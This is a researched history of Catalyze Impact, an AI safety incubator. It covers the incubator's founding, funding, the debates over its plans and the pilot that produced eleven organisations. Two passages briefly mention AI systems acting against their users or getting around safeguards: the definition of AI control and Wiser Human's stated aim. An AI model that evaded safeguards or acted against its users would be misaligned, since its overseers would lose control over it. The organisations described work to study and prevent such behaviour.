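# Catalyze Impact: the founding and early history of an AI safety incubator

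## Who founded Catalyze Impact, and what was it first meant to do?

Catalyze Impact is a non-profit that helps people start organisations working on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It introduces prospective founders to co-founders, advisers and donors, and offers them a stipend while they set up. By March 2026 it had helped start about 15 organisations, according to its own programme page, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *The Program*. Alexandra Bos, a recent graduate living in Amsterdam, started Catalyze in 2023 to help individual researchers work on AI safety without an employer. Some months later, she turned to helping people found organisations.

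An incubator takes in people who want to found an organisation, often before they have a team or a settled idea, and gives them training, advice, a chance to meet co-founders and sometimes their first money. Charity Entrepreneurship runs one for new charities. Bos had reached its last round of selection, among roughly the top 3% of more than 1,000 applicants. When Catalyze Impact announced its own incubation programme in November 2023, it described the programme as similar to Charity Entrepreneurship's.

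Much of the early record is on two discussion sites, the EA Forum and LessWrong. The EA Forum serves the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. LessWrong is about reasoning, and a large part of the AI safety field publishes and argues there. People use both sites to announce projects and look for staff, and commenters are often researchers or organisers.

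### Research on personal grants

In 2023, some AI safety researchers worked for AI companies, universities or a small number of non-profits. Others, known in the field as independent researchers, lived on personal grants. Many of these came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within effective altruism. The fund's report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) records 327 grants worth about $12.2 million over the sixteen months to the end of that April. Not all of them went to AI safety, but they included a one-year stipend of $220,000 for the researcher Alexander Turner and $100,000 to cover half of Vanessa Kosoy's stipend for two years.

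Oliver Habryka, who evaluated both grants, said he arrived at such sums by starting from what industry would pay and subtracting 30%. He also thought that self-employed people should generally earn 20 to 40% more than employees, to make up for the health insurance, payroll taxes and administration that an employer would otherwise cover.

Money was also getting scarcer. Applications to the fund rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, while donors gave less. At the end of 2022 the fund raised its standard to a level that would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. It also temporarily put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that still passed. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fund paid out only $5.4 million over those eleven months, and the share of applications that succeeded fell from 37%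 to 19%.

Training programmes, meanwhile, kept producing people who wanted such work. The best known was MATS, then called SERI MATS, which paired promising researchers with experienced mentors for eight weeks. It has since grown, and Kidd, who co-leads it, says it has supported 446 researchers. Catalyze drew founders and advisers from MATS and from the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office that later hosted the in-person part of Catalyze's pilot.

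### The plan of June 2023

Bos set out the first plan in a call for a co-founder that Catalyze Impact posted on the EA Forum, with applications due on 8 June 2023. She estimated that only 100 to 300 people in the world were doing AI safety research, though many more wanted to. Research organisations had trouble growing and opened few positions, which left people who had trained for the field, including MATS graduates, without jobs in it. Bos saw three options for them. They could do research or a PhD in another academic field and hope it would make them better at safety research later. They could take a job in capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. Or they could try to get a grant and work alone.

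Independent research suited few people, for reasons that had little to do with research talent. Independent researchers have to raise money, set their own schedule, find colleagues and accept a large career risk. Bos argued that these demands drove capable people out of the field or delayed them, and might even push some towards capabilities research. More people could do the job if someone else handled the parts that were not research.

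Catalyze would do so through four services. It would help promising people who had no grant yet to get one. It would run peer support networks and match researchers with mentors, so that they got feedback, found collaborators and did not become isolated. It would offer coaching to provide the structure and accountability of an ordinary job. Finally, it would offer fiscal sponsorship, in which a funder pays a grant to an established charity, the charity handles the paperwork, and the researcher draws the money as a sort of "employee". Bos expected this to make fundraising easier, because the sponsor would be tax-exempt, and to give the researcher an institution to put on a CV.

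Bos also claimed that researchers would start sooner and get more done, and that those who later applied to research organisations would bring better experience. She warned that if Catalyze made independent research too attractive, people might stop applying to organisations or founding them. She thought this unlikely and promised to watch for it.

*Training People to Work Independently on AI Safety*, a similar short proposal on the EA Forum, also called for an "independent researcher incubator" in response to the same shortage of jobs and of people to manage new staff. Like Bos's Catalyze, it offered advisers, teammates and light coaching, but it would also have paid researchers, either enough to work full time or enough to get established before they raised their own money. Catalyze would not fund researchers itself, so the number of people it could help still depended on funders such as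 the Long-Term Future Fund, which was then accepting a smaller share of applicants.

### What readers asked

The argument depended on whether trained people were unable to find jobs. One reader asked for the figures, suggesting that Ryan Kidd of MATS should have them. Bos replied that she was curious too, but that MATS was still compiling what its graduates had gone on to do.

Another reader thought that much of the plan already existed, and named overlapping projects including MATS, AI Safety Camp (a programme in which newcomers try out research in teams), the Long-Term Future Fund and Nonlinear, which also described itself as an incubator. Bos answered that Catalyze would start where MATS and AI Safety Camp stopped, with people who had already trained. She said it would not compete with the Long-Term Future Fund, because it would mostly support researchers who already had grants. She saw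 hardly any similarity to Nonlinear beyond the word "incubator".

The reader replied that Nonlinear let people apply to more than 45 AI safety funders with a single application, and that it offered mental health and productivity grants to anyone working on AI safety full time, including independent researchers. Bos conceded the point and said that Catalyze might direct its researchers to these services. In later comments, she described regular coaching calls with Kat, one of the people who ran Nonlinear, as very helpful. She wrote that none of Catalyze's planned services was new, and that most of the added value lay in combining them for one group of people.

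A reader of the same call on LessWrong asked where the mentors would come from. This was a serious problem for the plan, because many people in the field saw mentorship as one of its main bottlenecks, and matching researchers with mentors would not produce more mentors. Bos promised the matching but did not say how she would find mentors, and the people best able to give advice were already in demand at MATS and elsewhere.

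Another commenter worried that a lot of promising research seemed to need the most advanced AI models, which people outside the large companies often couldn't access. The commenter suggested that Catalyze could make agreements with those companies or focus on subjects that could still be studied well with smaller models, such as mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. A second commenter replied that outsiders could do far more than this implied. Conceptual work needs no model at all, and this commenter, who had just moved into experimental work, had more questions than time to answer them using systems the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The first commenter agreed that plenty of work was possible without advanced models, but argued that not much of it would still matter if very powerful AI arrived soon, and that an incubator with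 scarce resources should choose accordingly. Bos said she had considered helping researchers get computing power but had not thought of access to models, and called it a very good suggestion.

Bos had also expected independent researchers to place more "bets", meaning they would pursue more research directions. She thought this variety would help because the field had no agreed framework. One reader doubted that the field gained from more people inventing their own theories of alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). The reader acknowledged that independent researchers need not do this, since they can still work within an established approach and with others who share it. Bos promised to study the arguments the reader had linked to.

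In a side discussion about online chat groups, a commenter tentatively argued ("Imo. Maybe.") that small, loosely connected groups explore more widely because their members feel less pressure to keep up with the general conversation. In the commenter's view, everyone gains if one group finds a good solution that others can check, and a group that goes wrong mostly wastes only its own time.

One prospective user, who already did alignment research alone, asked what obligations would come with being an "employee". Bos replied that there would be none that limited the research, and she opened a channel for independent researchers in an existing Slack workspace. In another comment on the EA Forum, she asked the Long-Term Future Fund whether it would view three people more favorably if they applied as a research group when each fell short of the standard for an individual grant. This was already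 a step away from the plan for independent researchers.

### The people

Bos offered applicants a full-time, remote post as co-founder. The salary would depend on need and on how much money the founders raised, and the new co-founder would help shape the pilot, which Bos hoped to start in July. She had a bachelor's degree in governance, economics and development and had been involved in effective altruism for about two and a half years. For a year and a half she had led the 16 organisers of TEDxLeidenUniversity, a student-run series of talks. She told applicants that she had little technical background.

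Lightspeed Grants, a quick-funding scheme with a budget of $5 million, funded Catalyze Impact that summer. Habryka (2023) had announced the scheme in *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* the day before Bos's deadline. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which organises grant rounds for the investor Jaan Tallinn and others, lists $30,000 from Tallinn through Lightspeed to "Bos Catalyze Impact". After getting this money, Bos told a reader that the pilot would run in the last quarter of the year.

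When Catalyze Impact published a funding proposal in late 2023 on Manifund, a website where donors back projects directly, it had a "core team" of three. Kay Kozaronek had worked in business consulting, gone through MATS and co-founded Cadenza Labs, an AI safety research group. In *Work With Me*, a guide for potential co-founders and colleagues, he describes himself as a self-taught generalist. Gábor Szórád had worked in operations and business for 15 years, leading teams of between 5 and 8,200 people in Europe, Asia and the Middle East. He had spent 2023 learning about AI safety and volunteering in the field. The two men supplied much of what Bos lacked, Kozaronek on the technical side and Szórád in management. It is not clear whether either joined Catalyze through the June call.

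It is also unclear whether Kozaronek or Szórád held the title of co-founder. The proposal says Bos "initiated" Catalyze, and it calls Kozaronek a "co-founder" only of Cadenza Labs. The event page for Catalyze Impact's *Q&A with Jaime Sevilla on founding Epoch AI* calls Bos a co-founder, which implies at least one other founder, but neither page names one. The safest description is that Bos started Catalyze and that Kozaronek and Szórád were members of its early core team.

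The board of the Catalyze Impact Foundation had a say in the team's important decisions. One member, Stan van Wingerden, ran operations and finance at Timaeus, a new organisation studying how AI models develop during training, and had earlier been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading fund. Another, Magdalena Wache, was a former MATS participant with a master's degree in machine learning who had helped found the European Network for AI Safety. Wache was also an independent researcher, with first-hand experience of the working life that the June plan was meant to make easier.

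Catalyze also had two advisers. Jan-Willem van Putten had co-founded Training for Good, where he led work on European AI policy, and had started several other ventures. Ryan Kidd, a physicist by training, was co-director of MATS and had co-founded LISA, where he sat on the board. He advised Catalyze without pay. When he later made a grant to it, he listed his ties as conflicts of interest: Kozaronek had been a MATS scholar, many of the people Catalyze hoped to recruit would be MATS alumni, and Catalyze wanted to rent space in the office he had helped set up.

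## Why did Catalyze turn to creating organisations, and what were the objections?

By the autumn of 2023, Bos and her colleagues had decided to help people found research organisations rather than work alone. They announced the plan on 21 November in Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubation Program*, a short post on LessWrong and the EA Forum. It invited engineers, researchers, generalists and entrepreneurs to express interest in an incubator for such organisations.

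### From too few jobs to too few organisations

The only reason the announcement gave for the programme was that AI safety had too few organisations. Catalyze Impact explained this more fully in its funding proposal on Manifund. It blamed the shortage of research jobs on the slow growth of existing organisations, as it also did in its June call for a co-founder. Catalyze did not expect them to grow faster soon, because expanding is hard and not always the best choice for an organisation.

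In June, Bos had concluded from the same shortage that the field could grow through individuals on grants. The Manifund proposal instead described independent research as a fallback for people who could not find a job. It also discussed experienced people in other fields, who had hardly featured in the June call. They might move into AI safety for a good job, but independent research "is not a good option if you have a mortgage and family". The June plan's coaching and peer networks would not have given them a steady salary.

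Catalyze added that it had asked people who had started or wanted to start an organisation what obstacles they faced and what support they would like. It did not report how many people it asked or what they answered.

Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made a similar case in 2023. He guessed that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The low figure was for people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the high one was for those who would need up to half a year and a decent mentor. He based this on Apollo's own applicants and on the people he saw other organisations reject, but admitted that he had no solid method and was biased as a founder. He thought it was normally wiser to join an existing organisation than to start one, but that AI safety was an exception because many of the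 people who would staff new organisations could not otherwise contribute. He therefore thought little would be lost even if more than half of the new organisations failed.

### How Bos chose the idea

Bos had compared many possible projects before committing to one. In January 2024 she described her method in *Deciding what project org to start*, a guide for others facing the same choice. She based it largely on materials from Charity Entrepreneurship.

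She first collected about 85 ideas without judging them. To reduce these to ten, she used a weighted factor model, a table that scores each idea on criteria such as impact, motivation and personal fit, and gives some criteria more weight than others. She advised spending one to four minutes on each idea at this stage. Four people who knew both her and the subject reviewed her top 30 and told her which scores they would change and which ideas they would move into the top ten.

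Bos then spent four to six hours on each of the ten ideas, writing reports on the evidence for it and the most likely reasons it would fail. She spent another 15 to 20 hours on each of the best three before picking one. She did not think she could put an accurate number on impact, so she made it the focus of the written reports instead of scoring it in detail. She did all this alone, and wrote that next time she would do it with a small group.

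It is not certain which plan the process produced. Bos wrote that she had used it to decide to found Catalyze, whose plan by June 2023 was to support independent researchers. In its Manifund proposal, however, Catalyze Impact said it had compared dozens of ways to build up the field and found the incubator particularly promising. It also said Bos had been doing such research "over the past months". This suggests that the research led to the incubator, or at least continued after the June plan. Bos did not publish her list, her scores or the ideas that came second and third, so readers could not check why an incubator had ranked first.

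### Would an incubator create the right organisations?

Catalyze Impact's announcement drew no comments on the EA Forum, but on LessWrong a reader whom Catalyze addressed as "Joe" wrote a long one. Joe thought the programme was a good idea but saw a gap in the argument for it. Joe argued that although a great world would have many more AI safety organisations, it does not follow that the world gets better whenever many new ones start, or that an incubator makes it better by helping them start. Joe answered "maybe" to both claims, and Catalyze's case depended on the second.

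Joe's main reason for doubt was that organisations' impact could easily vary by a factor of a hundred, and some would do harm. An incubator would therefore matter mostly by making a few very good organisations more likely or a few very bad ones less likely, so it should not simply try to launch as many as possible. Joe did not think Catalyze could leave this judgement to funders, because Catalyze would have information, time and influence over founders that funders lacked.

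The best organisations were also likely to be among the hardest to create. New organisations tend to do what others already do, because that is where the skills and jobs are, and familiar work is easier to explain. An incubator that makes founding a little easier for everyone does little to change this. Joe compared it to lowering every branch of a tree, but people still pick the lowest fruit first. It would be better to lower the highest branches, for example by putting a lot of effort into founders whose ideas were hard to explain.

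Joe expected the way people measure success to add to the problem. Researchers get little or no direct feedback on whether their work makes advanced AI safer, so an incubator has to use indirect measures. Catalyze's targets included money raised and papers at leading conferences. Joe warned that the most obvious measures are usually the ones everyone else is using, and that adopting them helps a project get funded but steers it away from neglected work.

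Finally, Joe objected to the expectation that a new organisation should have a concrete plan within a few months. Hobbhahn had argued that a new team did not need a great research agenda and could spend a year or so repeating or extending other people's work while it built skills. Joe wanted teams to have that time to understand the problem better and form new approaches. He thought six months of funding was too little for this, because a team that tried something risky might have to close when the money ran out. He considered two years of guaranteed funding a more realistic minimum. Joe knew that Catalyze did not control how long funding lasted, and suggested that it make the case for longer funding to funders and collect data on how new organisations fail.

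Catalyze Impact replied that some of these points were valid and that it would consider them, but did not answer them individually. The plans on Manifund suggest that the worry about familiar projects was justified. A panel of experts would judge research proposals partly on whether they had a clear path to impact, which favours ideas that are easy to explain. Participants would also have only three months before presenting their organisations to funders. However, Catalyze intended to choose panel members with diverse opinions, which might have given an unusual idea a better chance of finding a supporter.

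### Could it create another AI company?

Another LessWrong reader claimed that all the leading AI companies had come from attempts to found AI safety organisations, and asked how Catalyze would avoid repeating this. Someone else disputed this history, saying that Anthropic had planned from the beginning to build larger and larger models, and that DeepMind did not seem to have been an attempt at a safety organisation. This commenter agreed, though, that concern for safety had motivated the companies, and that the people involved had known they would be building the most advanced models.

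Catalyze Impact answered that it would select participants for their values and focus on impact. It would also help founders choose a suitable legal structure, write a charter that made it legally harder to abandon the original purpose, and vet investors and board members.

Selecting for values does not address the readers' concern, since by their account people who cared about safety had helped build those companies. Charters and careful choice of investors are more promising because they can still restrain an organisation after its founders change their minds, but Catalyze was only offering to help with them. When it asked for further ideas, a reader suggested that it keep an option to buy each organisation for a billion dollars, so that founders would have less reason to make it worth more than that. Catalyze did not respond in the thread.

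In the Manifund proposal, Catalyze rated the chance of accidentally speeding up capabilities research as low. One reason to agree was Hobbhahn's earlier argument that an organisation with less than about $50 million probably could not train models close to the most advanced ones. He acknowledged that a small organisation could still publish research that helped larger companies train such models, and recommended that organisations consult trusted outsiders and be careful about what they publish.

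### Ryan Kidd's grant

Kidd, the MATS co-director who advised Catalyze, gave it $15,000 through Manifund and explained why in a comment on its proposal. He wanted more organisations to employ the people MATS and similar programmes were training. He also wanted more groups that test and audit AI systems, more competent founders to take up government and commercial money for AI safety, and support for neglected research ideas. He had seen many MATS participants who wanted to found something, but most had no experience of it and knew few suitable co-founders. He considered an incubator the most obvious solution and knew of nobody else preparing to run one.

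Kidd had reservations about the team. Neither Bos nor Kozaronek had much experience of founding or expanding organisations, and nobody in the core team seemed to have significant experience of AI safety grantmaking or of deciding which problems matter most, a serious gap for people who would have to choose between research proposals. Kidd thought Szórád's business experience partly made up for this, as did the advice he and van Putten could give on selecting applicants. He still recommended that Catalyze find an adviser who had made AI safety grants, and ideally another who could judge research that might help capabilities as much as safety.

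Kidd also doubted that there were enough strong researchers to start many viable organisations right away. He advised Catalyze to test the quality of founders and projects, and the interest of funders, with a minimal version of the programme before investing in a large one. Catalyze had similar doubts, and in its list of risks it rated a shortage of suitable technical participants as more likely than a shortage of entrepreneurs. Many people who would make good employees cannot lead a research organisation, so the shortage of jobs that had inspired the programme did not guarantee a supply of founders.

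The grant was $15,000, enough for about three months, because Bos had told Kidd that Catalyze could operate for about a month on $5,000. Kidd thought this was more than enough time to get money from a larger donor, and he did not want Catalyze to fail because of a short gap in funding.

Kidd disclosed other conflicts of interest. Funders might judge MATS by what its alumni achieved, so MATS stood to benefit if Catalyze helped those alumni found organisations. He received no income from LISA, the office that Catalyze hoped to rent, but he wanted it to succeed. He gave the money in a personal capacity, not on behalf of MATS or LISA. His assessment is the most detailed that any funder published at this stage, though he was already helping the project when he wrote it.

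### The money

Catalyze wanted $635,000 to run a three-month programme for up to 20 participants, including two months in London. The three largest costs were $149,000 for accommodation, $146,000 for participants' stipends and $139,000 for the salaries of four full-time staff over eight months. The rest would pay for offices, travel, lunches and guest lecturers, with a 15% reserve. Participants would get about $2,400 a month, which Catalyze called quite low.

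If Catalyze raised less, but at least $260,000, it would try to run a reduced programme. It could hold more of it online, accept only 16 participants, shorten it to two months or ask people to pay for their own accommodation. Catalyze thought participants would find it harder to judge potential co-founders online, and a smaller group would give them fewer to choose from. It also thought a shorter programme would leave them little time to prepare for fundraising, and the cost of London housing could keep some of them away.

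Catalyze's early funding included $30,000 from Lightspeed in August 2023, when Catalyze was still planning to support independent researchers. Lightspeed Grants received about 600 requests, worth around $150 million in total, in a round that was expected to pay out between $5 million and $10 million. Through Manifund, Bos received $15,000 from Kidd and three smaller donations of $500, $277 and $200. She withdrew the full $15,977 and later reported that it had gone mainly on salaries and running costs before the pilot was funded.

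The third and largest was a grant of $122,507 from the Long-Term Future Fund. Longterm Wiki dates it to October 2023, but this is probably too early. In its Manifund proposal, published in late 2023, Catalyze said it was still applying to the Long-Term Future Fund, as well as to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy, a large foundation. Catalyze also doesn't appear in the Long-Term Future Fund's table of awards from May 2023 to April 2024, but that table is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues report that 13 grantees asked the fund not to publish anything about their grants and another 25 asked it to withhold their names.

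The wiki's dates are also imprecise. It lists an $8,673 grant to the researcher Carson Ezell under April 2023, while the fund's table lists it under July. April and October each begin a quarter, so the wiki may be recording only the quarter to which the fund assigned a grant. The fund awarded Ezell's grant after that quarter had ended. If the same happened with Catalyze, the fund could have assigned the grant to the last quarter of 2023 and awarded it in 2024, most likely after April. Such a delay may have helped Catalyze, because the fund's standard was highest around September 2023 and fell afterwards. The fund has since closed, and a Transformative AI Fund has replaced it, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

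In mid-2024, Bos reported that Catalyze had raised about $130,000, enough to run "an adjusted version" of the programme. The sum was a fifth of the original budget, half of the stated minimum, and less than Catalyze had budgeted for its own salaries.

Bos did not list the sources of the $130,000. The three known grants add up to $168,484, so the figure cannot include all of them in full. It was most likely the Long-Term Future Fund's grant plus a few thousand dollars from elsewhere. Adding the Manifund donations to that grant would give about $138,500, which is also fairly close, but Catalyze had been using those donations to cover its expenses while it looked for money for the pilot. The other known grants total only about $46,000, so most of the $130,000 must have come from the Long-Term Future Fund or from donors Catalyze did not name.

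### Work before the pilot

Bos had told donors that the first $15,000 to $20,000 would keep the team going and pay for small, cheap, mostly online trials of the programme. With up to about $60,000, Catalyze could also have hosted a few founders in person. The Manifund donations reached only the lower level.

Catalyze Impact spent part of this period advising founders directly. It ran a one-week product design sprint with a new organisation working on evals, which are tests of what AI systems can do and how they behave. It also consulted regularly with founders of other young organisations, helping them with their main problems and introducing them to possible co-founders and funders. Its networking events included one for many of the main evals organisations, held around an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area. About 25 people came to a dinner on AI safety entrepreneurship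 in London, and about 40 attended a question-and-answer session with three founders.

By mid-2024 Catalyze had also received about 130 expressions of interest in the programme, more than six for each of the 20 places it had originally planned. People clearly wanted such a programme, but filling in a form takes little effort, and the number does not show how many of them could lead a research organisation, which was Kidd's question.

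### Sixteen months of delays

Catalyze postponed its pilot repeatedly, and changed what it was for along the way.

| Planned start | Programme | Where Catalyze gave the date |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Support for independent researchers | Comments on Catalyze Impact's call for a co-founder |
| Last quarter of 2023 | Support for independent researchers | Bos's reply to a reader after the Lightspeed grant |
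| First quarter of 2024 | Incubator | Catalyze Impact's Manifund proposal |
| Second quarter of 2024 | Incubator | Catalyze Impact's announcement of November 2023 |
| Around August 2024 | Incubator | Bos's progress update in mid-2024 |
| November 2024 (actual start) | Incubator | Catalyze Impact's final report on Manifund |

The incubator itself started seven to ten months later than the Manifund proposal had planned. A shortage of money probably caused much of the delay, since Bos had told Kidd that his grant would improve the odds of a fuller pilot "later in 2024". Staffing also contributed, as Catalyze was still hiring in mid-2024 and planned to open applications in June, once it had finished. Catalyze Impact's *AI safety incubation program applications open* gave an extended deadline of 8 September, by which time the programme should already have been running. The call was still for technical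 research organisations and offered participants a stipend on request.

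## How did the pilot work, and what came out of it?

Catalyze ran its pilot, which it labels "Winter 2024/25", from November 2024 to February 2025 and finished it with eleven organisations. It later wrote in a job advertisement that more than 200 people had applied. Participants worked online until the end of 2024 and the London part began in January 2025, though Catalyze calls the programme "London-based".

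### From application to London

Catalyze Impact looked for three kinds of people in its call for applications, which closed on 8 September 2024. Technical applicants needed research or engineering experience and a good understanding of AI safety, for example from MATS. Generalists needed practical skills such as finance, law or hiring, or experience founding something, but had to know only as much about AI safety as an introductory course teaches. All-rounders had some of both. Everyone had to have a preliminary plan for a research organisation or be willing to join someone who did.

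The application itself was useful for some people. Ronak Mehta, a machine learning engineer who had just finished MATS, built a weighted factor model for it, the same kind of scoring table Bos had used to choose her own project. The result was rough, but it pointed Mehta towards automating AI safety research, which Mehta had not really considered before.

In the online phase, participants tried out possible co-founders by doing projects with them, and developed their plans for an organisation. Towards the end, they decided whether to continue with their co-founder. Catalyze then assessed whether the pair was a good fit for London.

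The London phase was for participants to build their organisations and prepare to raise money. They could ask for a stipend, meet other people in the field and take their problems to experienced mentors and advisers. Francesca Gomez, one of the founders, recalled weekly sessions in which Catalyze's team and mentors gave candid feedback. Participants then pitched to funders in early February.

Catalyze had planned one month online and two in London, but with about a fifth of the original budget, it roughly reversed that split. Participants now had to choose a co-founder online, which Catalyze had expected to be harder. They could keep testing the match in London, but had only about a month there before meeting funders.

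Catalyze did not report how many people it admitted to the online phase or how many dropped out before London. It named 16 founders at the end, fewer than 8% of the number who applied.

### The two funding networks

Catalyze Impact recruited funders into two networks, one for non-profits and one for companies. The non-profit network, the Seed Funding Circle, was for people and organisations able to donate at least $15,000 a year. It would consider three to six proposals in each round, and Catalyze thought around $50,000 to $300,000 from it could get a new non-profit started. Donors could choose between the proposals themselves or leave the decision to independent experts in AI safety.

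The Investor Network was for venture capitalists and other private investors who could invest at least $20,000 a year. Most of the companies they would see had never received investment. Catalyze told investors that these companies could profit from growing demand for technology that makes AI safer to use and easier to govern, and cited a forecast that this market would reach $276 billion by 2030.

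Catalyze expected to hold two rounds a year, each taking members between two and ten hours. Members of either network could turn down every proposal. Catalyze also asked donors to be comfortable with a "hits-based" approach, in which a few big successes make up for many failures. Joe, the LessWrong commenter, had viewed incubators similarly, but had also wanted founders to have two years of guaranteed funding. The pilot offered founders introductions and a stipend, but didn't guarantee them money afterwards.

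### The eleven organisations

After the programme, Catalyze Impact introduced the organisations on the EA Forum, describing each one's plans and the funding it wanted. Two of them, Wiser Human and Luthien, worked on AI control, which looks for ways to prevent harm even if an AI system acts against the people using it.

| Organisation | Founders | Aim | Legal form | Money sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
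| Wiser Human | Francesca Gomez, Seb Ben M'Barek | Find out which safeguards AI systems could get around, and design better ones | Probably non-profit | $400,000 |
| Unnamed ("stealth") | Jacques Thibodeau | Automate AI safety research | For-profit | $400,000 |
| TamperSec | Jonathan Happel | Protect AI hardware from physical tampering | For-profit | Up to $1.5 million, plus $500,000 for a transparency project |
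| Netholabs | Catalin Mitelut, Christian Larsen, Jamie Boyd | Build realistic computer models of brains, using recordings from mice | For-profit | Not stated |
| More Light | Jay Ready | Protect insiders who speak up about AI companies | Non-profit | About $700,000 |
| Lyra Research | Ronak Mehta | Automate AI safety research | Probably non-profit | $100,000 |
| Luthien | Jai Dhyani | Make AI control ready for everyday use | Non-profit | $500,000 |
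| Live Theory | Sahil | Develop research methods that use AI to adapt ideas to different contexts | Non-profit at first | $100,000 to $500,000 |
| Anchor Research | Diogo Cruz | Test how AI systems behave when they run for days or weeks | Probably non-profit | $50,000 to $200,000 |
| Aintelope | Angie Normandale, Joel Pyykkö | Make AI safer by imitating biological and social mechanisms | Non-profit | $475,000 |
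| AI Leadership Collective | Rupi Sureshkumar, Cecilia Callas | Train employees of AI companies to improve safety there | Non-profit | $264,000 for six months |

The call had been for technical research organisations, but Catalyze interpreted this loosely. More Light offered legal and security help, and the AI Leadership Collective planned a fellowship for 25 employees of leading AI companies.

Joe had also worried that an incubator would mostly produce more of what already existed. Even this small group had some overlap, since two organisations worked on AI control and two on automating safety research. But few people would call recording the brains of mice or building a tamper-proof box for AI hardware an obvious project, so Catalyze does not seem to have favoured only ideas that were easy to explain.

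Some of the projects also raised the old question of whether an incubator might accidentally speed up capabilities research. A tool that automates safety research could probably automate other AI research too. Thibodeau planned to keep part of the system private and share it only with vetted researchers and organisations. This would reduce the risk, but Thibodeau also meant it to protect the company from competitors, and intended to use the technology in other important areas of research later.

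### Why so many had only one founder

Seven of the eleven organisations listed a single founder: TamperSec, More Light, Lyra Research, Luthien, Live Theory, Anchor Research and Thibodeau's company. This is a lot for a programme that spent its first phase matching people and planned to take pairs to London.

One reason is that some pairs split up, as Mehta and another participant did towards the end of January. Catalyze may also have let some people continue alone, but it did not explain why the seven had no co-founders.

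Other participants had started their organisations before the pilot and may have come mainly for advice and funding. TamperSec's team had been working full time since September 2024, with support from several other programmes and funders. Aintelope said in a progress report from early 2024 that its project began in 2022 and that it had registered a company in 2023. Pyykkö had been a member since October 2022, though Normandale was not yet on the list of participants.

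Catalyze almost certainly did not help to found Netholabs either. *Netholabs Ltd*, a company profile on the jobs site Welcome to the Jungle, gives the founding year as 2024 but no month. When Catalyze introduced it, Netholabs was planning its third animal research facility, a stage it could hardly have reached within a few months. Catalyze's count of eleven "incubated" organisations therefore includes at least two, and probably three, that it supported but did not help to found.

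A pair that breaks up during an incubator hasn't necessarily failed, because the purpose of a trial is to find out early whether two people work well together. Separating is harder once they own a company together. Mehta and a later co-founder owned theirs equally, and dividing it took time and care.

It is less clear that every founder needed a partner. Mehta came to think that "You need a cofounder" was partly a way for funders to limit their risk, and regretted not having worked alone from the start. But Mehta also described trying to build an organisation, do the research and run the computing infrastructure as three separate jobs, and often did them alone while also raising money, which suggests that a partner would have been useful.

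### How two founders became Coordinal Research

Catalyze lists Thibodeau and Mehta as the founders of two separate organisations, but they had already begun to work together. Mehta dates this to the end of January, just after the split with the first co-founder. They combined their projects as Coordinal Research. Its funding pitch on Manifund describes it as the former Lyra Research, merging with Vectis AI, which was presumably Thibodeau's unnamed company.

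According to the pitch, the team formed during the Catalyze programme, so this is a clear case of people finding a co-founder there. Catalyze had wanted to match technical people with entrepreneurs and generalists, but Mehta and Thibodeau were both technical researchers who had been through MATS. Thibodeau became chief executive and Mehta chief technology officer.

They also had to decide whether Lyra would be a for-profit company or a non-profit. Thibodeau had chosen a for-profit because it seemed the fastest way to grow, while Mehta had expected a non-profit. They remained unsure for months, until Mehta got tired of the question and spent a day setting up a for-profit company.

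### The first money

In Catalyze Impact's final report on Manifund, Bos named three promising organisations and reported how much each had raised through the Seed Funding Circle. Luthien had received nearly $190,000 within two months of starting, Coordinal $110,000 and Wiser Human $15,000. Together they had raised about $315,000. The ten organisations that gave a figure had asked for roughly $5 million to $6 million.

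Luthien raised about $187,000, according to Dhyani's Manifund funding request, *Luthien*. Of this, $150,000 was a single grant from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and the rest came from individuals who gave between about $5,000 and $20,000 each. The grant was almost half of all the money Bos reported for the three organisations, so Bos's total is weak evidence of wide interest among donors.

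It was also not enough for Luthien to grow. Dhyani, a former engineer at Meta, at first thought he was close to hiring a second person. After working through his budget in May 2025, he decided he needed about $100,000 more first, because he did not want to run out of money before Luthien had built something useful and tested it with real users.

Coordinal's funding is harder to credit to Catalyze. According to Mehta, a funder heard both founders pitch at Catalyze and turned them down, which Mehta understood because "the pitches weren't great". In April, someone from a shared workspace put Mehta back in touch with the funder. Mehta spent about three hours writing an email, and the funder agreed to support them. With help from a few others, they raised $125,000.

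This is probably much the same money as Bos's $110,000, since Mehta reports no success with grants in those months. Bos called it seed funding for a non-profit, but it became an investment in a company, in return for a right to future shares. The pilot had introduced the founders to the funder, which may well have mattered, but the founders needed another introduction and a better pitch to get the money.

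Wiser Human's $15,000 was far below the $50,000 Catalyze had suggested as the low end of what a new organisation would need from the network. Bos gave no figures for the other organisations or for the Investor Network, though Catalyze said "a number of" the eleven had received some initial funding.

### What participants thought of it

Participants estimated that the pilot had sped up the founding of their organisations by about 11 months on average. At the end of the online phase, 66% said their time in it had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing. At the end of the London phase, 85% said the same.

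These are good ratings, but the increase is not good evidence that the London phase was more useful. The people who did not go to London presumably did not answer the second survey, and they were probably less satisfied on average than those who went. The group was also so small that, if all 16 founders answered, each counted for about six percentage points.

Catalyze Impact later said that participants reported the programme had "either enabled the founding of their organization" or accelerated it by an average of 11 months. The 11-month estimate is weaker evidence. Founders know whether a mentor helped them, but they can only guess when they would have started without the programme, and a few very high guesses can raise the average a lot. It is also unclear how the average treats people who thought they would never have founded anything, or what it means for organisations like Aintelope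 that already existed.

Participants also had reasons to be generous. Catalyze had supported them and was introducing them to donors, and they might need its help again. Comparing them with similar people who did not take part would be more informative. For example, Catalyze could have asked the strongest applicants it rejected what they had achieved a year later. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because Catalyze had presumably chosen the people it thought most likely to succeed.

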